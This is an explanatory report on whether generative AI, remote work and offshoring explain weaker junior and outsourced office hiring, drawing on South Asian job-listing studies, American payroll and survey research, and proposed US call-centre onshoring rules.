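The first result is a 20% shortfall in listings compared with other jobs, although people often describe it as a 20% fall. Listings grew by an average of 41% for the most exposed jobs without complementarity and by 96% for the least exposed jobs.

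That rapid growth is a reason for caution, because part of it probably came from employers moving their adverts online. If factories started advertising online for machine operators later than banks did for programmers, listings for operators would have grown faster even without AI.

The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. The gap opened immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and hardly any call centre could have replaced its agents within weeks, although some employers may have held off hiring until they knew what ChatGPT could do. The slump in technology spending at about that time would also have hurt programmers more than teachers or machine operators. AI would explain the difference between junior and senior jobs well, but so could the slump, because companies that are short of money often stop recruiting juniors first.

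The overall numbers understate the danger to young people in South Asia. Only 7% of the region's jobs are both highly exposed to AI and unlikely to be complemented by it, compared with 15% in other developing countries, because so many people work on farms or in other manual jobs. But the exposed jobs are the ones many educated young people hope to get. The working-age population grew by about 16 million a year between 2010 and 2024, while the region added fewer than 10 million jobs a year.

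### How exports can grow without hiring

India's exports of technology services kept growing quickly while listings weakened. Across the six countries, listings for business services jobs, which include back-office work, IT and software, grew 35% more slowly than other listings after ChatGPT's release, and the pay offered fell 8% relative to other listings. By March 2025, employers asked for AI skills in 12% of business services listings, compared with 4% of other listings.

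This combination would fit with AI letting each worker produce more, but it could also have other causes. Indian firms had hired so many people in 2021 and 2022 that they could take on new projects for some time without recruiting. They may also have moved towards better-paid work, which brings in more money per employee. Export figures measure sales rather than hours, so they can't separate these explanations.

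*Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026), a set of slides based on the study, describes an export surge accompanied by "job losses" for younger workers with upper-middling skills. The evidence is of fewer job openings, not dismissals. This still hurts young people looking for a first job, but the number of people working in the industry may not have fallen.

If the productivity explanation is right, India can sell more office work abroad while hiring fewer beginners. The gains would go to the companies, their clients and the experienced staff who stay.

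### Multinationals' offices and their suppliers

The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (April 2026) looked at firms instead of occupations. The economists Jonah Rexer and Siddharth Sharma matched about 25 million job adverts from 437,300 firms with a database of business relationships. This let them distinguish multinationals' affiliates, suppliers to foreign companies and purely local firms. They measured each firm's AI exposure from the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT's release, and compared firms at the 75th percentile of exposure with firms at the 25th.

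| Firms compared | Extra change in job adverts after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| More exposed and less exposed affiliates of multinationals | −3.2% |
| More exposed and less exposed suppliers to foreign firms | −1.5% |
| More exposed and less exposed local firms | −1.1% |
| Suppliers whose foreign buyers were more exposed and less exposed | −10% |

The first three effects are much smaller than the 20% in the earlier study, partly because a firm can change whom it hires without hiring many fewer people. For example, a firm that advertises for 20 fewer call-centre agents and 18 more client managers reduces its total listings by only two. Rexer and Sharma found that exposed firms shifted towards jobs that are less exposed to AI and more complementary to it, though multinationals' affiliates shifted less than other exposed firms.

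The affiliates had the largest fall of the three types of firm. They may have adopted AI faster, since they advertised for AI skills more often than local firms did, or their parent companies may have found it easier to move work elsewhere. But the 3.2% comes from comparing affiliates with one another, so it doesn't mean that multinationals as a group reduced their Indian hiring, and it is compatible with rapid growth in global capability centres.

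The World Bank also estimates that South Asia lost 200,000 job openings between November 2022 and March 2025. This number looks too high for the assumption behind it. It is about 1.5% of all 13 million openings in that period, but the estimate is supposed to assume that AI affected only the most exposed quarter of firms, which had about 11% of the openings. A 1.5% fall among those firms would be about 21,000 openings.

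The 10% fall is the most direct evidence that AI abroad can reduce offshore work. Rexer and Sharma studied 1,824 suppliers and controlled for each supplier's own exposure. The fall was 12% among suppliers whose jobs had below-average complementarity, with no clear effect among the rest. Suppliers with exposed buyers didn't start asking for more AI skills, which suggests that the fall came from lower demand from buyers rather than from the suppliers' own use of AI. For example, an American insurer that automated its payroll would need fewer payroll clerks from its supplier in Chennai.

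Still, exposure measures what a buyer could automate, whether or not it did. Highly exposed buyers probably include many software and finance companies, which had other reasons to cut costs after 2022. This is a serious problem because the effect was about as large for manufacturing suppliers as for services suppliers. If buyers were mainly using AI to replace outsourced office work, services suppliers should have suffered more, whereas a general squeeze on spending would affect both.

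Industrial robots provide an unclear precedent. Rexer and Sharma cite an estimate that robots in the United States cost Colombia between 63,000 and 100,000 jobs from 2011 to 2016. Other research found that industries in rich countries that used more robots imported more from developing countries, because robots helped them expand and they needed more materials and parts. Robots reduced demand for the tasks they could do but raised demand for others, and the net effect varied.

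### More American customers, but for how many workers?

Six months later the outlook had improved. According to the summary of the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026), South Asian suppliers had gained American customers faster where both supplier and customer were in sectors more exposed to AI. The increase was strongest for highly exposed South Asian firms. The World Bank concludes that AI is creating new export opportunities.

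This result and the April study, in which suppliers with exposed buyers hired less, can both be true because the new result counts business relationships, not workers or money. Suppose a supplier in Hyderabad has ten American customers and 50 people working for each, or 500 in all. After AI makes its staff more productive, it has 13 customers, 30% more than before, but needs only 35 people for each, or 455 in all, which is 9% fewer. The two studies also compare different things. The April one follows suppliers that already had foreign buyers before ChatGPT, while a count of relationships can rise because suppliers find new buyers.

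The October result supports the idea that AI can make foreign suppliers more attractive. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because one new contract might employ 500 people or five. It also doesn't show what the American customers did before. A company that hires an Indian firm to build an AI system for its claims department may be creating new work, moving work from Ohio or replacing an older Indian contract.

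The industry's customers could still automate more. About 43% of formal firms in the United States use some form of AI, compared with about 23% in India, and the gap is wider for more sophisticated uses. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that AI could threaten Indian call-centre and entry-level technology jobs, according to IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026).

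### Is the work spreading to countries with less English?

If Baldwin is right about translation, English-language work should start to spread from India and the Philippines to places such as Vietnam. Such a shift would help distinguish the effect of translation from a general boom in outsourcing, which would also benefit India and the Philippines.

No good data show that such a shift has happened. The nearest evidence is on exports. *AI, Trade, and Industrial Policy in East Asia and Pacific*, a set of slides by Barattieri from May 2026, uses World Trade Organization figures to show that exports of computer services are booming in the Philippines and Malaysia, where businesses already use English widely. The slides also show that exports of "other business services" have grown more in India than in the Philippines since 2020, but both of those countries have plenty of English speakers.

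Growth in a new location wouldn't prove the point either. A call centre in Colombia may be serving Spanish-speaking Americans, for whom it needs no translation, or its client may want staff who work during American office hours. To test the argument, a researcher would need to know whether customers and agents have become more likely to speak different languages since translation improved, but trade statistics don't record either group's language.

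Slower job growth in the Philippines isn't clear evidence that AI is replacing workers either, because moving claims processing to Hanoi has the same effect on the Philippine job total as giving it to a chatbot.

It is also early to expect much movement, since clients sign contracts for several years and live translation of phone calls is newer than translation of text. Meanwhile, accent conversion and suggested replies in English help the established locations compete with new ones.

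AI translation could also help India and the Philippines win new markets. An agent in Manila who speaks no Japanese might one day answer calls from Osaka. The Philippine industry would then grow because of translation, but the country's employment total would not separate those jobs from new jobs answering calls in English.

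## Do offshoring, remote work or AI explain weaker junior hiring in rich countries?

Beginners are finding it harder to get office jobs in rich countries too. Suppose an insurer in Ohio used to hire ten trainee claims clerks a year and now hires six. It may have given the simplest claims to software or sent them to Manila, or its examiners may now work from home, where it is harder to train new clerks. These changes affect many of the same jobs and came within a few years of each other, so economists disagree about how much each one matters.

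### The case for AI

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) estimated that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

The August 2026 version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the gap at 19%, but measures it differently. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By this measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

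The 16% estimate now looks less reliable. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they improved their data processing. The simple comparisons barely changed, but estimates that account for firm-wide changes in hiring, as the 16% did, became more sensitive to how they are calculated.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use it to help with their work. High interest rates alone wouldn't produce that difference. Liu, Wang and Yu also estimated a relative fall of 12% in American adverts for jobs exposed to AI.

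Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to nine points and was only weakly significant. Graduate jobs may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The gap is larger in the ADP data, which over-represent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

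### Did the slowdown start before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the hiring slowdown, adverts for jobs more and less exposed to it should have moved together until ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then diverged. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a study by New York Fed economists, found that they began to diverge before 2022. There was no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023, even though AI kept improving. Within exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior positions moved roughly in parallel. The economists conclude that AI may have contributed to the slowdown but was not the main cause.

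Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, also used Lightcast adverts and did find an effect on the total number. They compared exposed and less exposed occupations within the same metropolitan area, industry and month, which controls for any slump confined to one city or industry. After ChatGPT's release, adverts in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% relative to the others.

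Cerina and colleagues found no AI effect specific to beginners. Adverts for junior positions in occupations exposed to AI fell more than those for senior positions, but this gap had opened in 2021 and 2022, and its trend did not change when ChatGPT came out. Once they accounted for how suitable each job had been for remote work, they no longer found an AI effect on the gap.

Job adverts are an imperfect guide to hiring. An insurer can post the same advert for trainee clerks two years running but hire ten people the first year and six the next, a drop that would appear in payroll data but not in the adverts. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* found no fall in adverts at firms that had adopted more AI, but it counted all of a firm's adverts together, which could hide a shift from clerks to engineers.

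The disagreement extends beyond the United States. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) cites a decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI in Sweden, but also studies that found no distinct change in junior hiring after ChatGPT's release.

### Working from home and the cost of training

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies of junior hiring have mistaken the effect of working from home for the effect of AI. Software developers and accountants can do much of their work at home, and AI can do or speed up much of it too, but neither is true of electricians. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often employers offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

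An invented example with 100 occupations shows how this can mislead.

| Type of occupation | Number of occupations | Change in junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure, often remote | 40 | −6 points |
| High AI exposure, rarely remote | 10 | −1 point |
| Low AI exposure, often remote | 10 | −5 points |
| Low AI exposure, rarely remote | 40 | 0 |

The junior share falls by an average of five percentage points in occupations exposed to AI and one point in the others. A researcher who ignored remote work would attribute the four-point difference to AI. But among occupations with the same amount of remote work, the share falls by only one point more in the exposed ones.

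To separate the two effects, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job adverts. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. The table shows the percentage-point change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of exposure.

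| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, junior share of hires | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, junior share of hires | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Remote work, share of adverts asking for three years' experience or less | −1.29 | −1.17 |
| AI, share of adverts asking for three years' experience or less | −1.03 | −0.15 |

Neither AI estimate in the last column is statistically different from zero. These figures track broad groups of jobs at individual firms, and comparing detailed occupations within states gave much the same pattern. Lambert and Schindler illustrate the scale by comparing financial analysts, who often work remotely, with carpenters, who can't. By 2025, about one in 20 new analyst positions had switched from a junior to a senior hire, relative to carpentry.

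They explain the result by the cost of supervising and teaching people at a distance. In their model, a firm hires a junior partly for the senior she may become:

value of a junior = (net output − pay + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (r + δ + λ)

Net output is what the junior produces minus the cost of the senior time she takes up. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which they leave, and r is the interest rate.

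Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainee examiner's net output exceeds her pay by $3,000 a year, a full examiner is worth $60,000 to the insurer, λ is 0.25, and r and δ add up to 0.25. The trainee is worth $36,000. If working from home takes up another $3,000 worth of an examiner's time each year and lowers λ to 0.20, the trainee's value falls to about $26,700. The insurer hires fewer trainees even though no software has taken over their work.

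Other research supports this explanation. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Natalia Emanuel and co-authors in which engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked near their colleagues, and the youngest engineers gained the most. The same researchers estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that hadn't, matching them on both kinds of exposure. The junior share of hires then fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had offered remote work. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent measure of which firms had adopted AI.

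That imbalance also affects their main result. Their remote-work score is based on what employers offered, while their AI score is a language model's judgement of which tasks AI could speed up. Remote work might appear to explain more of the fall in junior hiring partly because they measured it better. To check this, they simulated a labour market in which AI caused the entire fall but half the variation in the AI score was random noise. In a typical run, the method still attributed 0.79 points of the fall to remote work and 0.93 to AI. Only 4.8% of runs favoured remote work as strongly as their real results do, so this kind of noise could have exaggerated the effect of remote work but is unlikely to have created it.

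The choice of remote-work score matters more. Lambert and Schindler also tried Dingel and Neiman's classification, which records whether people could do a job from home rather than whether employers let them. In four of six tests with that classification, AI still had a clear negative effect on the junior share of hires. Remote work did too, so the results fit two causes better than remote work alone.

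### How much of the AI effect remains?

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026) tests the remote-work explanation with the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of workers. It scores each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, at each stage from before chatbots to today's agents. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, about 12 points out of 100, was associated with about 8% fewer workers under 30 between early 2023 and early 2026.

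The survey asks people whether they worked from home. When Dominski and colleagues adjusted for remote work in several ways, at least half of the decline remained, though some estimates were no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of their gap remained after a similar check using Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work data.

| Study | What it measures | AI effect alone | After allowing for remote work |
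|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of new hires | −1.6 points | −0.5 points |
| Dominski and colleagues | Number of workers under 30 | −8% | −4% to −7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth in employment at ages 22–25 | −18 points | −15 points |

The studies measure different things. If an insurer halves its hiring of both trainees and experienced examiners, the junior share of its hires stays the same, but it soon employs fewer young people. Lambert and Schindler say that their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring.

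Their data also end in 2025. In Dominski and colleagues' survey, the three-year decline was about 3% for the period ending in late 2025 and about 8% for the one ending in early 2026. AI agents were spreading at work by then, and a study that stopped in 2025 would have missed their effect. But both figures have wide margins of error, so chance may account for part of such a large change in a single quarter.

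Dominski and colleagues also found that customer service representatives accounted for 35% of the young workers lost in the most exposed quarter of occupations, followed by secretaries, human resources staff, management analysts and bookkeeping clerks. Computer and mathematical jobs contributed only 2% of the overall estimate, although their exposure had risen most. The decline was larger among young people without a degree than among graduates.

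About two-fifths of the estimate arises because young people's employment grew faster than expected in occupations less exposed to AI, such as nursing. When hospitals hire more young nurses, an insurer's hiring of clerks looks worse by comparison, even if the insurer hires as many clerks as before.

### Does remote work lead to AI or compete with it?

AI and remote work may not be separate influences, as these comparisons assume, because one may encourage the other. Baldwin and Okubo (2023), in *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes*, surveyed around 10,000 Japanese workers from before the pandemic to late 2022. Investment in remote-work software tended to accompany investment in automation software, and workers who expected more of one also expected more of the other. They took this as a preliminary sign that remote work and automation are complements. But a prosperous firm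 may buy more software of every kind, and the surveys ended around the time ChatGPT came out.

Two versions of an American study support different conclusions. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2025) compared the 10% of firms most exposed to generative AI with a weighted mix of other firms whose remote hiring had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the exposed firms cut remote hiring by about 19% relative to the comparison group. They cut hiring of all kinds, but cut remote hiring more sharply.

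The later version, Schubert (2026), focuses on how remote work affects AI adoption, and its abstract no longer mentions a fall in demand for remote workers. It uses competition for staff as an instrumental variable, because a firm whose rivals offered remote work had to offer more of it too, regardless of its plans for AI. Raising the remote share of a firm's job adverts by ten percentage points in 2021 and 2022 increased the share mentioning generative AI in the next two years by 0.4 points. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points, down from 2.2 in the earlier version, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

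Both effects could occur at the same insurer. For example, it might have moved its files online in 2021 so that its clerks could work from home, and hired people to run the new systems. Those changes would have made AI easier to install in 2023, and the AI might then have taken over some of the work the clerks did at home.

This means AI could have caused some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work. Suppose two insurers employ the same mix of clerks, so AI could do the same share of their work, but only one went remote. If that one also adopted AI sooner and then cut its trainees, their method would attribute the cut to remote work. However, Schubert's estimates of how much remote work speeds up AI adoption are fairly small.

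### Could offshoring be part of the remote-work effect?

Many jobs that can be done from home can also be done from another country, so some of the decline that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work could be due to offshoring. This is an inference that they did not test. Their data cover only four rich countries, so a trainee's job that moved from Ohio to Manila would disappear from the data.

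But their explanation also gives a reason to suspect offshoring. When examiners worked in the office, a trainee in Ohio had an advantage over one in Manila because someone nearby could correct her mistakes. Once examiners work from home, both trainees need supervision by video call, and the one in Manila costs less to employ.

Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on where jobs are located. It uses online professional profiles to track the staff of US-based multinationals. The table shows how these companies' workforces grew between 2019 and 2024.

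| Type of role | Abroad | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| More suitable for remote work | +48.7% | +34.2% |
| Less suitable for remote work | +28.6% | +28.9% |

Revelio Labs describes growth in the first row as 42% faster abroad, which is the ratio of the two rates. The difference is about 15 percentage points. The second row shows no difference, which suggests that it mattered whether a job could be done remotely. Pay mattered too. Employment abroad outgrew American employment by 29 points in roles where hiring abroad saved more than the median on pay, but by only 15 points in the others.

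AI can't have started this trend. The share of these companies' staff working abroad rose from about 27% in 2017 to just over 30% in 2024, and the rise slowed after mid-2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The rise also began before the pandemic, so remote work can at most have added to it.

The number of American staff in remote-suitable roles still increased by a third. To estimate roughly how many more there might have been, suppose 30 of every 100 people in these roles worked abroad in 2019. At the growth rates in the table, there would be about 45 abroad and 94 in the United States by 2024. If the share abroad had stayed at 30%, there would be 97 in the United States, or about 3% more.

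A 3% loss spread evenly over all ages is far too small to explain the gap among young workers. But if it fell entirely on the youngest tenth of the American staff, it would remove nearly a third of their jobs. The effect of offshoring on beginners therefore depends on whether companies sent junior or senior work abroad, and Revelio Labs did not divide the jobs by seniority. Companies also hire abroad to serve customers there, and those jobs might never have gone to workers in the United States.

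Other evidence suggests that offshoring isn't the main cause. Software engineers were among the fastest-growing groups abroad, increasing by 78%, but Dominski and colleagues found that computer jobs contributed almost nothing to the decline in young American workers. Customer service contributed most, and those jobs could have been replaced by AI or moved to cities such as Manila. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured broadly remained when they took outsourcing into account. In the 2025 version, it also remained after they excluded occupations that can be done remotely, which are the easiest to move abroad.

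In South Asia, adverts for exposed entry-level jobs lagged behind others, and the World Bank found slightly weaker hiring at the more exposed affiliates of multinationals. If American companies were moving beginners' jobs there on a large scale, entry-level openings should have done well. American trainees may still have lost jobs to experienced people abroad. For example, a bank that no longer wants to train anyone could hire a programmer in Bangalore with five years' experience for less than it would pay a beginner in New York.

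MIT's NANDA project found companies using AI to replace outside suppliers before their own staff, which suggests that AI would affect suppliers in Manila before trainees in Ohio. But the project relied on a limited set of interviews and survey answers rather than a representative sample of companies. Companies can also skip hiring a trainee as easily as they can end a supplier's contract, and that doesn't show up as a layoff.

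A general slowdown may also explain part of the weakness in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 for all age groups, in occupations more and less exposed to AI. This affects beginners most because they don't already have a job to keep.

Separating offshoring from these other causes would require data on the same company's hiring in several countries. *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), a Georgia State University study of ChatGPT's effect on hiring, uses data of this kind. It covers 77.8 million job adverts from 186 countries between 2021 and 2025, with more than 37,000 combinations of firm and country. If a bank's adverts for analysts fell in New York and rose in Bangalore, offshoring would be the most likely explanation.

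## What still keeps office work at home?

Even if translation were perfect and a claims examiner in Manila, Hanoi or Warsaw wrote as well as one in Ohio, an American insurer would still keep some claims at home because of time zones, knowledge of the client, supervision, licences, liability and rules on personal data. Licences and liability limit the use of both software and foreign workers, while rules on where data can go mostly limit the use of foreign workers, because the software can run in Ohio.

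Economists have measured these obstacles much less thoroughly than language. Galdin and Silbert estimated that South Asian applicants on Freelancer.com face a handicap of about $49. This is the nearest thing to a price for these obstacles, but it may reflect prejudice as well as practical worries.

### Time, client knowledge and supervision

Time zones protect jobs that need quick answers during the working day. An examiner, for example, may have to reach a hospital's billing office before it closes. Manila is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Ohio, but Bogotá is never more than an hour away. With perfect translation, time zones would often determine which foreign country got the work rather than whether it left Ohio.

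For customer service, distance can even help. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *FCC Call Center Comments Filed*, argues that foreign call centres make overnight cover cheaper and help companies cope with storms and outages. The Chamber was opposing limits on foreign call centres and gave no figures for these benefits. AI makes time differences less of a problem by answering routine questions while a colleague abroad is asleep, though it can do the same for a colleague in the same country.

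Account managers, tax advisers and senior claims examiners are harder to replace with workers abroad because they know their clients and the local rules. AI weakens this advantage where the knowledge has been written down. An examiner in Manila can ask it how long Ohio gives an insurer to pay a claim and get the same answer as an examiner in Columbus. The best evidence that AI can share recorded knowledge across borders is the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which an assistant trained on an American company's own chats helped agents in the Philippines even with unusual problems.

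Supervision matters most for beginners and for work that a manager can't specify in advance. The finding that engineers got more feedback when they worked near their colleagues suggests what distant staff miss, but a trainee working from home in Ohio misses it too. AI can make distant staff easier to supervise by checking every letter a Manila office sends, where a supervisor might have read one in fifty. But cheaper checking also lowers the cost of having a machine write the letters instead.

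### Licences and liability

American states license accountants, lawyers and engineers, and a foreign professional usually can't sign an audit or a set of structural drawings without such a licence. Licensing protects the jobs of people who sign the work more than the jobs of people who prepare it. Suppose a building's drawings take 40 hours to prepare and five to review. An engineer in Ohio could review them herself and send the preparation to Hanoi. Under state rules, she is generally expected to direct the work as well as sign it, so she would probably keep more than the five hours of review.

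AI could also do the 40 hours, but the licence would still require her signature. If AI speeds up her review, though, the country needs fewer people like her. There is little evidence on how much work licences keep at home. Data on where services cluster can't isolate the effect of licences because, as Collins pointed out, state rules can affect trade within the United States in ways that reveal little about trade with other countries.

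Liability protects jobs in which a rare mistake is very expensive. In the first section's example, moving a claim to Manila saved the insurer $17.50. Suppose one claim in 2,000 leads to a $50,000 loss that the insurer could recover from a contractor in Texas but not from one in Manila. That adds $25 to the average cost of handling a claim in Manila, more than the $17.50 saved.

Large outsourcing firms lower this barrier because, unlike a freelancer in Lahore, they carry insurance and own assets in the United States that a client can pursue in court. AI may reduce the number of mistakes, but a company that automates the claim has to bear the loss from those that remain or persuade its software supplier to share it.

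### Data protection and security

Data rules protect jobs that involve medical records, bank details, passwords or government files. AI can weaken that protection by removing names and account numbers before a file goes abroad. This works for a clerk who checks the sums, but less well for an examiner who needs the patient's full history.

Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, give an early estimate of how much such rules matter, based on the 35,575 most popular phone apps between 2015 and 2020. They used a language model to match each app to its developer's AI patents and so measure how much AI the app contained. To separate AI's effect from the tendency of successful developers to do more of everything, they used an instrumental variable based on the cost of AI.

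On average, AI multiplied an app's number of foreign users by about 14 (2.67 log points). The effect was half as large where the users' country strongly restricted the movement of data across borders. If the halving applies to the log points, as it usually does in this kind of estimate, AI multiplied foreign users by about four in those countries (e^1.335 ≈ 3.8), and the restrictions removed much more than half of the extra users.

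Sun and Trefler note that the countries with strong restrictions are usually autocracies, which may also block foreign apps or favour local ones. Their data also end before ChatGPT's release, and opening an app is a much smaller commitment than sending a company's claims to a foreign supplier. Later research has not settled whether the result applies to office work. The World Bank's studies of South Asian suppliers, for instance, compare firms by their exposure to AI rather than by the data rules their clients face.

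### Who can use the AI

Assuming perfect translation is also optimistic for some workers. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The sample included up to 250 people per country and excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations.

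In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knew English. In Asia and Africa, it was larger. This difference matched how well the models performed in each region's languages. On a test that gives 15 models the same exam questions in many languages, the average score was 64.6% for European and American languages, 58.1% for Asian and Oceanian languages, and 41.3% for African languages. Languages that scored below about 65% generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages hardly appeared at all.

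The sampling exaggerates part of this contrast. Because the sample includes at most 250 people from each country, a language spoken mainly in one country can't appear often, however many speakers it has. But the sampling doesn't explain why Arabic is rare, since people speak it in many countries. Daepp and Slaughter also warn that their study can't establish causes. The first people to try a chatbot in a poor country may be students who already know English, and schoolwork was the most common use in most countries.

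The pattern still suggests why AI may do least for the workers who most need help with language. Take a bookkeeper in Addis Ababa who speaks Amharic and a little English. If a chatbot handles Amharic badly, she has to describe the problem in English and judge whether the English answer is right. A colleague with good English can do both and uses AI only to polish the result. Cao and Li similarly found that non-native speakers on Upwork who were already fluent formed more connections with clients in rich countries.

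Models have improved since 2024 and now write most major business languages well, so the gap has probably narrowed more for workers who speak Vietnamese or Polish than for those who speak Amharic. Employers can also narrow it by choosing and paying for a tool and training it on the right documents. That favours workers in places with established outsourcing firms over freelancers in places without them.

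### What American politicians have proposed

Governments can add barriers of their own. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, adopted a set of proposals on foreign call centres in March 2026. They cover phone, mobile, cable and satellite television companies, so they would not apply to an insurer. In the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), the main proposals are:

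- Companies would have to ensure that staff at foreign call centres are proficient in written and spoken "American Standard English".
- Only a certain share of customer service calls could go through foreign call centres. The FCC asks whether 30% would be appropriate.
- Agents abroad would have to say at the start of a call that they are outside the United States, and transfer the customer to an American call centre on request.
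- Only call centres in the United States could handle transactions that involve information such as passwords, social security numbers or bank details.
- Companies could not use call centres in countries the government treats as foreign adversaries.

Suppose a phone company gets 1,000 calls, and 200 of them involve passwords or bank details. Those 200 would have to stay in the United States, and the 30% cap on sending calls abroad would apply only to the other 800. The company could then send 240 calls abroad, or 24% of the total.

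The FCC's proposed English requirement could remain a barrier to offshoring even if translation technology lets agents and customers understand each other. An agent in Hanoi with flawless live translation might satisfy every customer and still fail the requirement, because it applies to the agent's own English. The FCC also believes that staff who serve Spanish-speaking Americans need to know English, since they probably have to read scripts and account records in it.

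The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, from the Democrat Ruben Gallego and the Republican Jim Justice, would reach further, covering employers in any industry with at least 50 call-centre workers. An employer that planned to move 30% or more of a call centre's volume abroad would have to tell the Labor Department 120 days ahead or face a fine of up to $10,000 a day. The department would put the employer on a public list for up to five years, during which it generally couldn't get federal grants or guaranteed loans. An employer that already had a $10 million grant would owe $830,000 for each month on the list, or almost the whole grant in a year.

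The list would cover only companies that move work after the law takes effect, so an insurer whose calls already go to Manila would not be on it. But the bill would make businesses of any size disclose where their call agents are and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. Call-centre work under federal contracts would have to stay in the country.

The *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act*, or HIRE Act, which Republican senator Bernie Moreno proposed in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign people or companies for work that directly or indirectly benefits American consumers. This would cover almost any office work. The money would pay for retraining and apprenticeships. Companies also couldn't deduct the payments or the tax from their taxable profits.

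The lost deduction more than doubles the burden on a profitable company. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a deductible payment of $100 costs $79 after tax. Under the HIRE Act, the same payment would cost $125. An ordinary deductible expense would have to be about $158 to cost that much after tax, so the measure works like a 58% surcharge.

None of these proposals appears to have taken effect by early December 2026, and the FCC had apparently not issued a final rule. The HIRE Act was still in committee in March, according to BillTrack50, and the call-centre bill was still in committee in June, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. An earlier attempt to pass the HIRE Act by unanimous consent failed, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025). Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

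The FCC doesn't need a vote in Congress for its call center proposal, but it may lose in court. The proposal relies partly on a law against "unjust or unreasonable" practices by phone companies. Crenshaw argues that the law concerns practices related to prices, and that only Congress could decide whether American businesses may use foreign staff. Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026) reports that the main telecoms associations also dispute the FCC's authority.

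### How the Philippines and India have responded

The Philippine government has pushed back against the American proposals, and a Manila Bulletin editorial, *Protect IT-BPM’s global edge* (2026), supports it. The country's outsourcing association has started to look for other customers. In September it formed a coalition with banks, property developers and investment agencies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market* (2026). The association's outgoing president, Jack Madrid, said its strategy had shifted from adding staff towards AI skills and higher-value work, Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports. That shift would make the industry less vulnerable to automation and American law, but it offers less to school-leavers who hoped for call-centre jobs.

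India also depends heavily on the United States, which buys 54.1% of its exports of software and related services, according to the Indian think tank GTRI. In October 2026 the American government suspended Infosys, Wipro, Tata and five other technology companies from a scheme through which foreign staff can apply for permanent residence. Deccan Chronicle's *US Move Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India’s Exports* (2026) reports that GTRI advised India to prepare for restrictions on outsourcing too. The U.S.-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group, told the FCC that limits based on location would raise costs for American consumers and do little to stop fraud.

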